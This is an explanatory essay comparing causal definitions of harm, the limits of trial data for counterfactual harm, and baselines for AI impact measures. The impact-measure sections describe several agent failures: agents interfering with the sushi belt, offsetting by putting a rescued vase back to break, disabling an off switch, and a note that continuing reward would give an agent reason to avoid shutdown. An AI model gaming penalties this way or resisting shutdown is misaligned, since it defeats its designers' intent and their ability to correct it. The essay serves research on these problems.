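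The golf clubs example does not meet the first condition. Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so he is not below the default. But if Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him a set at the start of every season, the default plausibly includes clubs, and not getting them harms Robin. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

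The second condition is needed because the default may be impossible to achieve. For example, a patient with an incurable disease has an operation that gives her temporary relief. She is still worse off than the default of being alive and healthy, but the surgeon had no better option, so the operation did not harm her.

### The car that hits the fence

Their main example is a self-driving car on a highway that detects a stationary car it will hit in 8 seconds. The designers assumed that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car does not alert its driver and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. If the car had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. The driver says that with a warning he could have swerved around the stationary car and escaped unhurt.

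Beckers and colleagues assign the driver a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, which they treat as the default, 0.5 if he has the injuries from the fence and 0 if he has the injuries from a collision. Suppose the car could only turn into the fence or do nothing. On the comparative account, turning into the fence did not harm him, because 0.5 is better than 0. Under their own definition it did harm him, because if we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car and remove the turn into the fence, he is unhurt. The harm is not strict, though, since doing nothing would have left him worse off. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the car harmed him with good reason.

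The driver can reply that the model leaves out the option of alerting him. If the model includes that option, and he is right about his driving, then alerting him would have left him unhurt with nothing held fixed, and the harm is strict.

| Alternative to hitting the fence | What we hold fixed | Driver's utility | Verdict of Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | 0 | No harm from this comparison |
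| Do nothing | The car does not hit the stationary car | 1 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Alert the driver | Nothing | 1, if he is right | Strict harm |

Beckers and colleagues claim only that the model shows the two sides disagree over the list of options, not which side is right. Knowing this is useful to a court. A detector, however, needs someone to write the list in advance, and a manufacturer who leaves "alert the driver" out of the model also leaves out the strict harm.

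The default matters just as much. If the manufacturer persuaded everyone that a driver in this position could expect nothing better than the fence, the default utility would be 0.5. The driver's utility would not be below the default, so the car would not have harmed him, even if a warning would have prevented any injury.

### What each side objects to

The two definitions are close in the simplest cases and disagree in harder ones. Richens and colleagues show that, when there is one action, one outcome and no uncertainty, they can recover the rival definition from their own by taking the largest harm over all possible default actions, and then ignoring it if the person has reached her default utility.

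Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful, since comparing it with itself gives zero harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes a standard, reliable drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her illness. The drug clearly harmed her, but prescribing it seems to be the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be what a good doctor would do. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient wants to compare it with no treatment, and by that comparison it did.

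Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in the expanded version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reply that this leaves the original question unanswered. If any action can serve as the default, we get a separate verdict for each default but no single verdict on whether the drug did harm. They also object to letting the modeller choose which causal paths to ignore, because this gives the modeller another way to tailor the result. These objections are fair, but a modeller who chooses a default utility and a list of alternatives also has a lot of freedom.

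Richens and colleagues think the rival definition implies harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried to rescue him, that sharpshooter would have held fire but another would have killed the soldier, so the officer could not have saved him. However, the other sharpshooter did not in fact shoot, and under Halpern's test we can hold that fact fixed. A rescue would then have worked, so under the rival definition the officer's decision caused the death and harmed the soldier. It even counts as strict harm, because a rescue attempt would not have left him worse off.

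The step that gives the right answer about Batman's heart attack gives the wrong one here. Beckers and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the problem of actual causation is not fully solved. They discuss a similar case, in which an officer decides whether to order two soldiers to fire, and one of them is a spy who will do the opposite of what he is told. The victim dies either way, but the officer seems to cause the death only by giving the order. They write that adding norms about what officers should do could separate the two choices, but they set the issue aside because it affects theories of causation in general.

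In another counterexample involving the golf clubs, Batman keeps them and a thief named Eve robs Robin. She would not have dared to if Robin had been holding a club. The robbery puts Robin below his default utility, and Batman could have prevented it by giving him the clubs, so Batman harmed him under the definition of Beckers and colleagues. Richens and colleagues regard this as another failure to benefit. Beckers and colleagues accept that Batman did harm but deny that this is a criticism of him. They consider judgements of harm morally neutral, because nobody blames forest fires for the harm they do.

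They give a similar answer about a theft where someone else reimburses the victim. A man has $1, Alice steals some money from him by hacking his credit card, and a colleague gives him the same amount. By their definition the theft did not harm him, because he ends up with the $1 he could expect. Richens and colleagues say that stealing from someone is harmful whether or not anyone reimburses him. Beckers and colleagues reply that this makes sense only if "harmful" is a moral term.

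A neutral concept of harm is reasonable for describing what happened, but it would make a poor rule for an AI system. A capable system could prevent many misfortunes that it played no part in causing. If each one it fails to prevent counts as harm, a rule against causing harm would require it to intervene almost everywhere. The default action used by Richens and colleagues avoids this, as long as somebody has correctly decided what the system is obliged to do.

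The last objection is that testing for an actual cause can take too much computation. It requires searching through the possible alternatives and the sets of variables to hold fixed, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the model. In 2022 Beckers and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter in practice because models of harm would be small. Richens and colleagues answer that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, which nobody can search one by one. The 2024 version of the paper by Beckers and colleagues suggests that policymakers could simplify a large model before asking about harm. This would suit an inquiry after an accident better than a detector that has to check every action of a running system.

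### The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, sketch the definition of harm with a default utility in an appendix. Under this definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

They write that the actual definition of causation is more complicated, but that for their purposes it is enough to ask what would have happened if the alternative had occurred. This avoids the false accusation against the officer but brings back the problem of preemption. If the drone's only options are to bomb the refugees or do nothing, the refugees die either way, so by this test bombing them does not harm them. It counts as harm only if the model includes a better option, such as warning them about the rebels.

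The definition also requires more than their world model provides. It uses a causal model whose equations determine whether a repair would have held in the particular year when the levee broke, which the world model's forecasts cannot do. The framework does not rule the definition out, because its safety specifications can include counterfactual queries, but somebody would have to build the richer model.

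Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "an appealing starting point" but say that implementing it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Who sets the default

Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking about harm choose the default action, and compare this to choosing the control group in a medical trial. Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general rule for setting the default utility, and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. For instance, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life may agree on every fact and differ only about the default.

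That is acceptable for a dispute that can go before a judge, where each side argues for its own default. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do. In one case the software misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed, and the patient dies. Her family compares this with a doctor reading the scan, which would probably have saved her. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. A harm detector installed in the hospital would need a default before the patient arrived, and the hospital or the software's developer would probably choose it.

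In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, a specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally through collective deliberation. They do not say how a public would deliberate about a default utility. A default based on what people expect, like the waiter's tip, also changes as their expectations change. If an AI system ran a town's water supply slightly worse every year, the residents might come to expect bad water, and a detector that updated its default to match would find less and less harm.

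## What outcome data can and cannot show about counterfactual harm

Even if everyone agrees on the default action, measuring counterfactual harm requires knowing what would have happened under it. Researchers usually estimate an action's effect by comparing groups of people, as in a medical trial. This works well for averages, but two actions with the same average effect can do very different amounts of counterfactual harm.

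Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so its survival rate is also 80%. But treatment 2, unlike treatment 1, kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment.

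How many such patients there are depends on how often the allergy occurs in people who would have recovered without treatment. Richens and colleagues assume that the two traits are independent. Half of the allergic 20% would then have lived, which is 10% of all patients. Out of 100 patients:

| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
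| Survives only with treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Survives only without treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Dies either way | 20 | 10 |

To judge an action in advance, Richens and colleagues average the harm *h*(*a*, *y*) over the outcomes that the action might have:

E[h | a] = Σ P(y | a) × h(a, y).

If survival counts as 1, death as 0 and the default is no treatment, this expected harm is the probability that a patient dies with the treatment but would have lived without it. It is zero for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2. The expected benefit, the share of patients who survive only with treatment, is 30% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the average gain over the default, which here is 30 points for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, but one that also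 subtracts a penalty proportional to expected harm prefers treatment 1.

### Why a trial cannot find the 10%

Each patient in a trial gets either the treatment or no treatment, so nobody observes which row of the table she is in. A patient who dies after treatment 2 might have lived without it or might have died anyway. The trial measures only sums of rows. The first two rows add up to the 80% who survive with treatment, and the first and third to the 50% who survive without it. Both columns have the same sums, so even an infinitely large trial would give the same results for both treatments. Those results are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 20%.

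Autopsies might show that every death after treatment 2 came from an allergic reaction. That would be enough for a process-based definition that counts every such death as harm, but autopsies do not show which of the dead would have recovered on their own.

Trial data alone determine the exact amount of harm only if everyone in one of the trial's groups has the same outcome. For example, if every untreated patient died, the treatment could not have killed anyone who would otherwise have lived. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

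### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

A designer might try to avoid harm without counterfactuals by choosing the agent's objective carefully. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, such as a patient's medical history, the drug she got and whether she lived. A designer who knows about the allergy could score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, and the agent would then choose treatment 1.

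Now suppose the agent moves to a hospital where the roles are reversed. Treatment 1 now kills some patients who would have lived, and treatment 2 kills none. Because the survival rates are the same as before, the agent would still choose treatment 1, even if it were retrained on the new hospital's data.

Richens and colleagues prove that, for every factual objective, some change in the environment makes it favour needlessly harmful actions. An action is needlessly harmful if the agent had another option with at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their proof uses two environments with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. Any factual objective ranks the actions the same way in both, so it must favour a needlessly harmful action in at least one.

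The theorem has several assumptions:

- The person's utility depends enough on outcomes. For the default and two other actions, the best outcome of each has to be better than the worst outcome of the others. A patient who cared only about which drug she got, and not whether she lived, would not qualify.
- No hidden factor influences both the agent's action and the outcome.
- The environment can change in any way that affects how outcomes follow from actions. The theorem does not say how likely a damaging change is.
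- The agent cannot simply choose the default. The default always has zero harm, so an objective that always rewarded leaving patients untreated would never be needlessly harmful. The proof excludes this by restricting the agent's options.

The theorem assumes a counterfactual definition of harm, so it does not show that harm ought to be defined that way. Someone who cares only about how many patients survive would see nothing wrong in either hospital. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent with a counterfactual objective would do better with the same data. To calculate expected harm, the agent would need a causal model that distinguishes the two hospitals, and that model would have to come from a source other than the data, such as pharmacology.

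Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a correct causal model is unlikely to be available in complex domains. They suggest that an agent without one could use the largest harm compatible with the data. For a treatment, this is the share of patients who survive without it or the share who die with it, whichever is smaller. This choice is cautious, but it gives 20% for both treatments, so the agent would again have no reason to prefer treatment 1.

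Richens and colleagues also apply their definition to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Maximising the average improvement gives a dose of 19.3 mg a day, and a heavy penalty on harm lowers this to 17.3 mg. By their estimate, a lower dose could remove 90% of the harm while giving up only 2% of the improvement. These estimates also depend on their assumption that part of the random variation in a patient's outcome would have been the same at any dose, so that it cancels out when doses are compared. A model that drew this variation afresh for each dose could fit the trials just as well and would give a higher figure for harm.

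### How many choices did the system change?

The same problem arises when an AI system influences people's choices. Suppose people choose between A and B, and a randomised experiment gives half of them advice from the system. Without the advice, 40% choose A, and with it, 52% do. The average effect is 12 percentage points, but the system may have changed the choices of many more than 12% of the people it advised, because some may have switched from A to B while others switched from B to A.

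Everyone belongs to one of four groups. Let *s* be the share who choose A with or without the system, *u* the share who choose A only with it, *d* the share who choose A only without it, and *n* the share who choose B either way. The experiment gives two equations, and the shares have to add up to 100%:

s + u = 52%, s + d = 40%, s + u + d + n = 100%.

Three equations in four unknowns leave one quantity free. In terms of *s*, *u* = 52% − *s* and *d* = 40% − *s*. No share can be negative, so *s* is at most 40%. It can be as low as zero, which leaves 8% for *n*. The share that the system moved towards A is therefore between 12% and 52%, and the share it moved away from A is between 0% and 40%.

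| | Fewest choices changed | Most choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| A with or without the system | 40% | 0% |
| A only with the system | 12% | 52% |
| A only without the system | 0% | 40% |
| B with or without the system | 48% | 8% |

The system changed 12% of choices in one case and 92% in the other. Even if its average effect were zero, it could have influenced many choices. If the share choosing A was 40% both with and without the system, the system could still have changed 80% of choices, half toward A and half away from it.

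Calculating such ranges is called partial identification. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), the economist Charles Manski and others unified and popularised these methods in the late 1980s and 1990s. In general, the range runs from the lowest to the highest value of a counterfactual probability across all causal models that fit the data and the assumptions, as in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026). In the example above, standard software can find these values by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) extends this approach to arbitrary counterfactual questions when nobody has a full diagram of which variables affect which, using only the partial ordering of the variables implied by the question. These methods make the ranges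 easier to compute, but once a range is as narrow as the data and assumptions allow, only more data or stronger assumptions can narrow it further.

### What narrows the range

The simplest assumption is that the system moves nobody away from A. Then *d* is zero, and the system moved exactly 12% of people towards A. An experiment can refute this assumption but can't confirm it. The assumption is also doubtful for advice, since people who distrust AI might choose B because the system recommended A. One could instead assume that what a person chooses with the system is independent of what she would choose without it, as the allergy and natural recovery are in the medical example. Then the system moved about 31% of people towards A and 19% away from it, but independence is hard to believe when the same person is making both choices.

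Data on subgroups can narrow the range without assumptions of this kind. Suppose that half of the people in the experiment are under 40, and that the system affects the two age groups differently:

| Group | Choose A without the system | Choose A with it | Moved towards A | Moved away from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 90% | 30–40% | 0–10% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 14% | 0–14% | 6–20% |
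| Everyone | 40% | 52% | 15–27% | 3–15% |

The overall averages are the same as before, but the ranges are much narrower. Under Dawid and Senn's formulas, the lower limits rise because the average effect has opposite signs in the two groups. The upper limits fall because A is popular in one group and unpopular in the other. These data also refute the assumption that the system moved nobody away from A.

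Estimating counterfactuals over long sequences of decisions usually requires stronger assumptions. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate a clinician and an AI assistant who treat a patient with sepsis over many steps. In one run the treatment fails, and the researchers estimate that it would have succeeded with 82% probability if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. To get a single figure, they assume noise monotonicity, which restricts the counterfactuals that a model can imply. Every decision process of the kind they study has a model that satisfies this assumption, so outcome data alone cannot refute it.

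### Should unobservable harm affect decisions?

Dawid and Senn argue that doctors should not base treatment decisions on these quantities, and call the approach "dangerously misguided". They mainly criticize *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), in which Mueller and Pearl want to know how an individual would respond both with and without a treatment. They also say that Richens and colleagues rely on a similar idea.

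The dispute centres on an example from Mueller and Pearl. In a trial, 49% of men recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it. These results alone are compatible with the treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 21% of men. Mueller and Pearl then add data on men who chose for themselves, of whom 70% took the treatment and 30% declined it. Men who took it and recovered made up 49% of this whole group, and men who declined it and recovered made up 21%.

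Combining the two sources gives an exact answer. The trial implies that 49% of men would recover if all men took the treatment. The men who would choose it account for all of that 49%, so none of those who would decline it would recover with it. Similarly, the men who would decline it account for all of the 21% who would recover if nobody took it, so none of those who would choose it would recover without it. The treatment therefore saves 49% of men and harms 21%.

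Dawid and Senn ask what a doctor should do with these numbers if he doesn't know which men want the treatment. Suppose he takes "first, do no harm" seriously and treats patients only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. Since 49% is less than three times 21%, he treats nobody. Only 21% of his patients then recover, when 49% could have recovered with treatment. Dawid and Senn think a doctor should choose the treatment with the higher chance of recovery, given what he knows about the patient.

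Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, similarly write that if policymakers optimise for counterfactual utility, more people will generally die. They add that patients almost never learn what would have happened to them otherwise, so nobody can directly check whether such a policy succeeded. They also note that medicine accepts treatments that trials find no worse than the standard one, even though some patients may die who would have lived on the standard treatment. They say they promote neither approach.

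Mueller and Pearl reply that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies" (quoted in Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*). The trial average favours treating every man, but it does not show the 21% whom the treatment harms. In Mueller and Pearl's view, the counterfactual analysis reveals them.

Sarvet and Stensrud answer that comparing averages also reveals these harms, if the comparison uses the same data. The treatment raises the recovery rate from 0% to 70% among men who want it and lowers the rate from 70% to 0% among men who don't. A doctor who asks these men what they want and follows their wishes would see 70% recover, which is better than if he treated everyone.

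They also prove, more generally, that for a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, trial data establish that a treatment counterfactually harmed somebody only when they show that it made outcomes worse on average. Adding data on patients' own choices can also establish harm, but only when the combined data show that the treatment made outcomes worse on average among those who want it or among those who don't. The result assumes that the patients in the two datasets are alike, which Dawid and Senn consider very unlikely in practice. They describe an arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, in which even patients who took the same drug had different outcomes in each part.

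Sarvet and Stensrud's result weakens the case for using counterfactuals to detect harm, but it does not make the two approaches equivalent. It concerns whether the data prove that any harm occurred, and the amount of harm can still matter. In the example from Richens and colleagues, neither approach would detect harm from treatment 2, although it kills 10% of patients who would have lived. Dawid and Senn's objection about lost lives doesn't apply there, because both treatments have the same survival rate, so choosing treatment 1 loses no lives on average. But outcome data can't show which treatment to avoid.

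A test for the allergy would be more useful than an estimate of the 10%. The hospital could give treatment 2 to everyone without the allergy, and all of them would survive. It could give treatment 1 to the rest, and 80% of them would survive if the traits are independent. Overall survival would be 96%, and the hospital would need to know only the average outcomes within each group. If no such test exists, someone with good evidence of how the drugs work could still reasonably prefer treatment 1.

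When a range remains, an agent that cares about counterfactual harm needs a rule for choosing between policies. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) discusses two remedies. One is to judge each policy by the worst case in the range, which can be too conservative and may not yield a recommendation. The other is to use only additive utilities, whose expected values depend on the separate outcome rates that a trial can measure. But a utility that adds a penalty for each patient a treatment kills is not additive, so this remedy excludes the kind of harm aversion that Richens and colleagues propose. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that other rules, such as minimising the largest possible regret, can lead to different decisions even with unlimited data.

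### Questions that averages can answer

Comparing averages can show which policy leads to more recoveries and can sometimes prove that a system did harm. In the influence example, if A is worse than B for everyone, the experiment shows that the system harmed at least 12% of people compared with giving no advice. Experiments on AI manipulation often report average differences of this kind.

Averages are much less informative about individuals. Suppose a woman chose A after getting the system's advice and wants to know whether it changed her choice. With the system, 52% of people chose A, and those among them who would otherwise have chosen B make up between 12% and 52% of the whole group. If nothing else is known about her, the probability that the advice changed her choice is therefore between 23% (12/52) and 100%. The probability is exactly 23% if the system never moves anyone away from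 A, so a developer who assumes this gets the lowest estimate of influence that the data allow.

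## Baselines in impact measures and how each one fails

Outcome data rarely show what would have happened otherwise. In a simulated world, a researcher can find out by running the simulation again with a different action. Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems have used such simulations to compare baselines. Each of the main baselines rewards bad behaviour in some environment, even when the agent has a perfect model of what would have happened otherwise.

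A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room can reward it for delivering the box, but can't list everything it should leave alone on the way, such as a vase in its path. Designers hope that an impact measure, which penalises changes to the world in general, will cover whatever they forgot to list. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe an AI that maximises

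U = u − μR,

where u is its success at a task such as filtering spam, R is how much it changes the world, and μ is a weight. They put an upper limit on u, so that success at the task can't make up for an unlimited impact.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" uses as its baseline the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To give that world a probability above zero, the paper proposes a thought experiment in which the start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then estimates how much being turned on changes the probabilities of millions or even billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

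In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested a version for agents that learn from rewards. At each step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline state, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty stops a robot from breaking a vase to save a second but still lets it break eggs for an omelette. Finding that weight may be hard. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer who slowly lowers a very high weight could go from an AI that does nothing to a dangerous one in a single step.

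An impact measure can penalise changes that are neutral or good, so it is not a definition of harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may then choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. A better deviation measure could fix this, whereas the baseline is meant to separate the changes the agent caused from those that would have happened anyway.

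### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. A measure that uses this baseline compares the world before and after, as the temporal account of harm does, so it also counts changes that the agent did not cause.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without touching the dish. A penalty for changes from the starting state counts the meal against the agent, because the sushi starts out uneaten. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent prevents a change it did not cause in order to avoid a penalty.

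A natural remedy is to compare the present state with the one that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. "Nothing" can mean that nobody turned the agent on, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper. It can also mean, as in Krakovna and colleagues' work, that the agent was on but took a "noop", an action with no effect, at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that these two baselines can differ, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

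This baseline fails in another of their environments, where a vase is moving towards the end of a belt and will break if it gets there. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step it spends away from the baseline. If it saves the vase and leaves it alone for the remaining 18 steps, it ends with 32 points. If it saves the vase and then puts it back on the belt to break, it may spend only 3 steps away from the baseline and end with 47. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes the good it has done because returning to the baseline lowers its total penalty.

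Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed the third baseline, the state that would exist now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. This removes the reason for offsetting, because the agent is penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, and from then on the safe vase is part of the baseline.

On its own, however, this stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, when the comparison takes place. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. To catch the damage, the agent has to simulate two futures when it acts and compare them. The vase breaks if the agent puts it on the belt and then does nothing, but not if the agent does nothing from the start of that step.

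These simulations, known as inaction rollouts, have to end somewhere or give less weight to distant effects. Turner and his co-authors compare the two futures at a single later moment, so they miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step but discount more distant steps. Under their formula, a loss that first appears *m* steps after the action counts for γᵐ of its full size, where γ is a discount factor below 1. If γ is 0.99, a vase that breaks 2 steps later counts for 98% and one that breaks 500 steps later for less than 1%.

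*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes essentially this comparison as a future-inaction baseline, in which the default world is the one where the agent stops acting from now on. The paper notes that this baseline requires only causal reasoning about what an action will do, not counterfactual reasoning about a past that never happened. In this respect, the baseline resembles the guardrail that compares releasing an answer with staying silent.

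### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each state and updates it through trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

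The researchers scored each agent with a performance function it could not observe. They rescaled the scores so that the best possible performance scores 1 and the unsafe behaviour scores 0. They paired each baseline with three deviation measures. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state, while relative reachability and attainable utility measure how the agent's options differ between the two states.

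| Environment | Unsafe behaviour | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Inaction at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Fails, except with unreachability | Works | Works |
| Vase | Puts the vase back on the belt | Works | Fails with most measures | Works |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner | Fails with unreachability only | Fails with unreachability only | Fails with unreachability only |
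| Off switch | Disables the switch | Works | Fails with option measures that count only losses | No result in this study |

In the sushi environment, the starting-state baseline scored 0 with both option measures. It avoided this score with unreachability only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

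In the vase environment, the baseline of inaction since the start scored 0 with discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability. The agent avoided offsetting with undiscounted unreachability, and with undiscounted relative reachability if the penalty counted only losses. These two undiscounted versions penalise only irreversible changes. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty for the agent to offset. The agent also avoided offsetting some of the time with one version of attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues think this was probably because the learning had not converged.

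The table reports each combination at whichever of eight values of β, between 0.1 and 300, performed best. A combination listed as failing therefore failed even at its best weight. The successes may be too optimistic, because the weight was chosen using a hidden score that a designer wouldn't have outside a test environment.

In both belt environments, the unsafe behaviour also doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Interfering with the sushi takes no extra steps, and by the time the agent could put the vase back, it already has its reward, so even a tiny penalty can decide what it does. The experiments show which way each baseline pushes an agent, but not how strong a competing reward it could overcome. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, which is better than agents with the failing penalties scored.

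The penalties did help in the box environment, where the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner it can't be moved out of. The agent without a penalty scored 0. Agents penalized with either option measure scored close to 1 with all three baselines.

The stepwise baseline with an option measure did best across the three main environments, together with undiscounted relative reachability and inaction since the start. But none of these environments required an agent to undo something it had started, and the stepwise baseline later had problems with tasks that did.

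### When doing nothing means a crash

The 2018 paper ends with a case its gridworlds don't cover. An agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A crash would also spill the coffee in the car, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to avoid spilling it.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Inaction is usually safe for a cleaning robot but can be disastrous in tasks that need continuous control, such as driving. Returning to the starting state does not always help either, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. They suggest that experts could write a safe default policy, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as the default for the car, but add that such a default is hard to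 define without reference to the task.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, say that a baseline should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. If the default turns out badly, the agent did not cause the bad outcome, so it should not count as a side effect of the agent's actions.

This is a reasonable reply when the agent has not acted yet. It is less convincing for the stepwise baseline, because the default at each step includes the results of the agent's earlier actions. If the agent accelerated to 100 km/h a minute ago, it is partly responsible for a crash now being the default. Even if a human put the car in that position, the coffee remains unprotected.

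### The door and the red light

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, describes a deeper problem with the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent could prevent this by closing the door behind it.

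Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points. When the agent opens the door, the simulation of doing nothing from then on ends with a broken vase, so the agent loses 10 points. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it does not restore the 10 points. If the deviation measure counts changes in both directions, closing the door could even add another 10-point penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the measure compares the outcome with a house where the agent never opened the door. Leaving the door open then carries a 10-point penalty and closing it carries none, at least for the vase.

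Her other example is a car that must accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps moving by default. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to stop.

Stopping at the light, closing the door, and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are all forms of offsetting, since the agent is undoing the effects of its own earlier action. A baseline that allows offsetting allows all three, and the stepwise baseline rewards none of them. They differ in their relation to the task, since opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, whereas keeping the vase off the belt is the goal of the other task.

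Krakovna therefore proposes returning to the baseline of inaction since the start and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The agent would get a reward for every step in which the vase is safe, instead of 50 points for taking it off the belt. If that reward were 3 points and the penalty 1, the agent would earn 2 points a step by leaving the vase off the belt. If it put the vase back, the vase would break and the agent would soon earn nothing.

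Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of the rewarded states. Some tasks also have no distinct completed state. Finally, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem. The last objection is the most worrying, because resisting shutdown is a much more serious failure than breaking a vase.

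As a fallback, Vika's post suggests restarting the baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward, and assuming inaction from then on. After the agent rescues the vase, the new baseline contains a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. In the store example, the agent gets its reward only on arrival, so until then the baseline still has the door closed. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. A reward at every step would restart the baseline at every step, and the stepwise baseline's problems would return.

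Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, so that the agent would be free to undo anything except the effects of reaching its goal. This would distinguish the door case from the vase case, but it requires an accurate graph and a task with a definite goal state. They leave open how to handle tasks without such a state.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing during that period. The agent might still offset its actions within the period, and it would miss effects that come later. Naiff and Goel think this may be acceptable, since short-term offsetting is often harmless and a robot that opens a door to get groceries should close it again. Undoing something from long ago is more dangerous because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. But the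 designer has to choose the length of the period, and while a day might be enough for the door, a policy about a town's levee might need years.

### Paying to lose an option

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (July 2020). In his example, a robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button. Its penalty depends on how well it could pursue one other goal, standing on a red button, so the robot is penalized for moving closer to the red button or further from it. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and comes within 3 squares of the red one, while a detour of 46 steps stays at least 7 squares away.

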